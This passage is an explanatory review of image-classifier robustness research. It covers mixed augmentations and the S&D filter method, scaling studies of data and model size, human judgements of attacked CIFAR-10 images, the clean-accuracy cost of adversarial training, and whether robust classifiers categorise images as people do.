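Mixed augmentations expose a network to more varied images. AugMix applies several image operations to a picture and blends the results. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, so 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture make an image labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with and without its own addition, S&D. The results in the table all appear to use ResNet-50. The errors are mean corruption errors, so lower is better. ImageNet-C̄ is a set of ten further corruptions.

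| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C̄ error | Clean accuracy with S&D | ImageNet-C error with S&D | ImageNet-C̄ error with S&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 75.4% |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 71.1% |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 79.5% | 61.5% | 65.0% |

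Improving accuracy on corrupted images doesn't have to reduce accuracy on clean ones. AugMix, Mixup and the modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, all improved both. The blur before subsampling that Zhang tested against one-pixel shifts also raised clean accuracy slightly. The corruption results are averages, so they don't show which types of corruption the classifiers handled better.

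### Keeping the filters that change least

S&D is based on the observation that corruption changes the outputs of some of a network's filters much less than others. Yang and colleagues ranked the filters in the first stage of a ResNet-18 by the size of this change, then switched off half of them. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when they kept the half that changed least.

Early in training, S&D compares each filter's responses to clean and corrupted images and keeps the half whose responses change least. It replaces the others with rearranged copies of the filters it kept, for example by flipping them or shuffling their channels. Ordinary training then continues. The selection adds about 0.01% to the time of each epoch in which it runs, and the finished network is no slower.

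In the table, S&D lowers the ImageNet-C error by 3.6 to 5.0 points and clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The gains on the ten further corruptions are much smaller, and with AugMix the error rises slightly. Yang and colleagues also report a version that combines models and recovers most of the lost clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. With artificial corruptions, the score for overlap between predicted and correct regions rose by 2.3 to 6.3 points. With real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow, the change ranged from −0.3 to +3.8 points across six networks, and was within 0.3 points of zero for four of them. Improvement on artificial corruptions therefore gives only a rough idea of the benefit on the road.

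### More training data or larger models?

Larger datasets could reduce sensitivity without any special training method. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered pictures with random colour changes, two families of geometric masks, pasted objects and the ImageNet-C corruptions, and also tested the models on a set of artistic renditions. They describe all of these as attacks, but they set no limit on the size of the change and did not use the models' gradients. The results are therefore little evidence of how the models would handle the most damaging small change to an image.

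Their measure is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. On average, this failure rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But the larger models tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. A formula that includes both gives

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters).

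Increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted failure rate by about 13 percentage points if model size is ignored, but by only 2 points if model size is held constant. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so even the second estimate does not isolate the effect of adding data.

Data quality may matter more than quantity. The model with the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models of similar size did nearly as well, but were trained on about 155 times as many images.

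Training on the altered images had a narrow effect. Zimmerli and colleagues put coloured geometric masks on half of the training images for a ResNet-50. The network then coped with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not with new colours. With the strongest masks, six people who classified the pictures averaged more than 93% accuracy, compared with about 87% for the best models tested.

### How far can adversarial training scale?

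Bartoldson and colleagues ran a more controlled study of scale in adversarial training itself. They trained more than 200 combinations of model and dataset for CIFAR-10, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The models were WideResNets, a wide form of ResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million synthetic ones for each dataset. They measured the quality of the synthetic images by their Fréchet inception distance from the real ones, where zero is the best score.

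They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from the number of parameters N, the number of images D and the image quality. For perfect image quality, the formulas reduce to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and it is higher when image quality is lower. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one version of the formula to four sets of synthetic images, and it accurately predicted the loss for two others.

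The formulas suggest that model size and the amount of high-quality data should grow at roughly the same rate. The previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. The largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

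Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching their estimate of human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Their record run took more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the trend by up to a factor of a billion. It also assumes that the type of network and training stay the same. The exact figure is therefore very uncertain, but the results strongly suggest that scaling up current methods alone would be impractical.

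Their network still led RobustBench in July 2026, so the public record on this test has stalled, though progress may have continued elsewhere.

### When an attacked image no longer fits its label

The predicted limit could mean that part of the test is impossible. To investigate, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 classified them and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three team members then classified the unaltered versions.

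On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get all 7,371 other attacked images right, which gives a human accuracy of 90.46% on the full test set. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure.

That 10% is an average error rate, not the share of images that had changed class. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. In one example, the attack changed a horse enough that people disagreed with its label.

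People were about 25% more accurate on the unaltered versions but still got more than a tenth of them wrong, so some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. The pictures are small and blurry, and the ones the network gets wrong probably include many of the hardest.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The score could only go up, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's errors. Attacking another network would produce different images, so a fixed list of exclusions would not be fair to every classifier. The size of the problem is uncertain because only three people, all from the research team, judged the images. Still, the images that fooled both people and the network are good evidence that a perturbation limit of 8/255 sometimes allows changes to what a CIFAR-10 picture shows.

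The agreement between the predicted limit and the human score is less convincing and could be a coincidence. The people saw images made to fool one particular network, whereas the predicted limit is for future networks, each of which would be attacked with images made to fool it.

### How much clean accuracy is lost?

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary classifier would have been. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 models in VanillaBench. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

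| RobustBench list | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

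The gap to the best ordinary model is useful for choosing between the best available classifiers, but it exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models may have better architectures or have been trained on far more images. The last column is a fairer estimate. It agrees well with the CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues, who used the same network design for both kinds of training and lost 7.9 points.

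The robust and ordinary networks can differ in training time, augmentation and extra data even when they share an architecture. Such differences probably explain why one robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points.

Losing a few points of accuracy can mean many more errors. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the error rate on clean images rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, which is more than two and a half times as many mistakes. This loss has shrunk since then. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues has higher clean accuracy and much higher robust accuracy than the 2017 network.

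### Is the trade-off necessary?

In some tasks, no classifier can avoid a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed such a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), which Bunzel cites for the view that the trade-off is inherent.

A task of this kind has one strong value and many weak ones. Suppose the strong value is 1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak values averages 0.03 for the first class and −0.03 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak value is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

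An attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can lower all the weak values of a first-class input until they look exactly like those of the second class. The strong value barely changes and still points to the first class in 95% of cases. But 5% of unaltered second-class inputs also have a strong value that points to the first class and weak values that point to the second, so the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. If it labels the unaltered inputs correctly, it mislabels the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common.

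Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Neither more data nor a larger network would raise this limit, because the attack makes members of one class identical to members of the other.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are well separated. If any two pictures from different classes are more than twice the budget apart, no image is within the budget of both. A classifier could then give every image within the budget of a picture that picture's label, and have perfect clean and robust accuracy. In CIFAR-10, two pictures from different classes would conflict only if they differed by at most 16/255 in all 3,072 values, which is very unlikely for separate photographs.

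This reply shows that the constructed task is a poor model of image datasets, but it proves only that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Training on a limited number of examples may still fail to find it. Ordinary networks also gain accuracy from the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues identified, which a robust network has to replace. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017, which suggests that at least part of the current loss in clean accuracy is avoidable.

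A classifier with a perfect score would be wrong by human standards on the invalid images in the human study. It would have to keep the label "horse" on a picture that people now see as another animal. It could do this without any conflict between test images because the classes are separate.

### Do robust classifiers categorise as people do?

If adversarial training made classifiers rely on the same features as people, they should agree with people on ambiguous images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they chose two of the classifiers and assigned each a different label, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched an image generator's output for a picture that each classifier would confidently give its assigned label.

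Ten people judged each of the 1,008 images by choosing between two labels. The classifiers matched individual choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed around those classifiers, while the majority vote of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8%. Even on images where all ten people agreed, each classifier matched them only about half the time.

People chose between the labels of two classifiers that disagreed on every image, so each choice matched exactly one classifier and agreement averaged about 50% by design. In a simulation, a classifier that categorised images as people do still reached about 86% agreement, but none of the classifiers tested stood out in this way.

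Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the images, provide better evidence. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, but a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with only 17 models. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs, because robust models may share some of the errors that the search exploited.

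These results are consistent with the models' robust accuracy, because adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of its training images, and the generated pictures did not have to be near any photograph. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar problem farther from real images, where even very robust networks assigned classes with high confidence to pictures that looked like static.

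Reznik and colleagues tested only robust models, so their experiment does not show whether adversarial training moves a classifier closer to human judgement. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues suggests that it can. Using MNIST and CIFAR-10, they made images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one.
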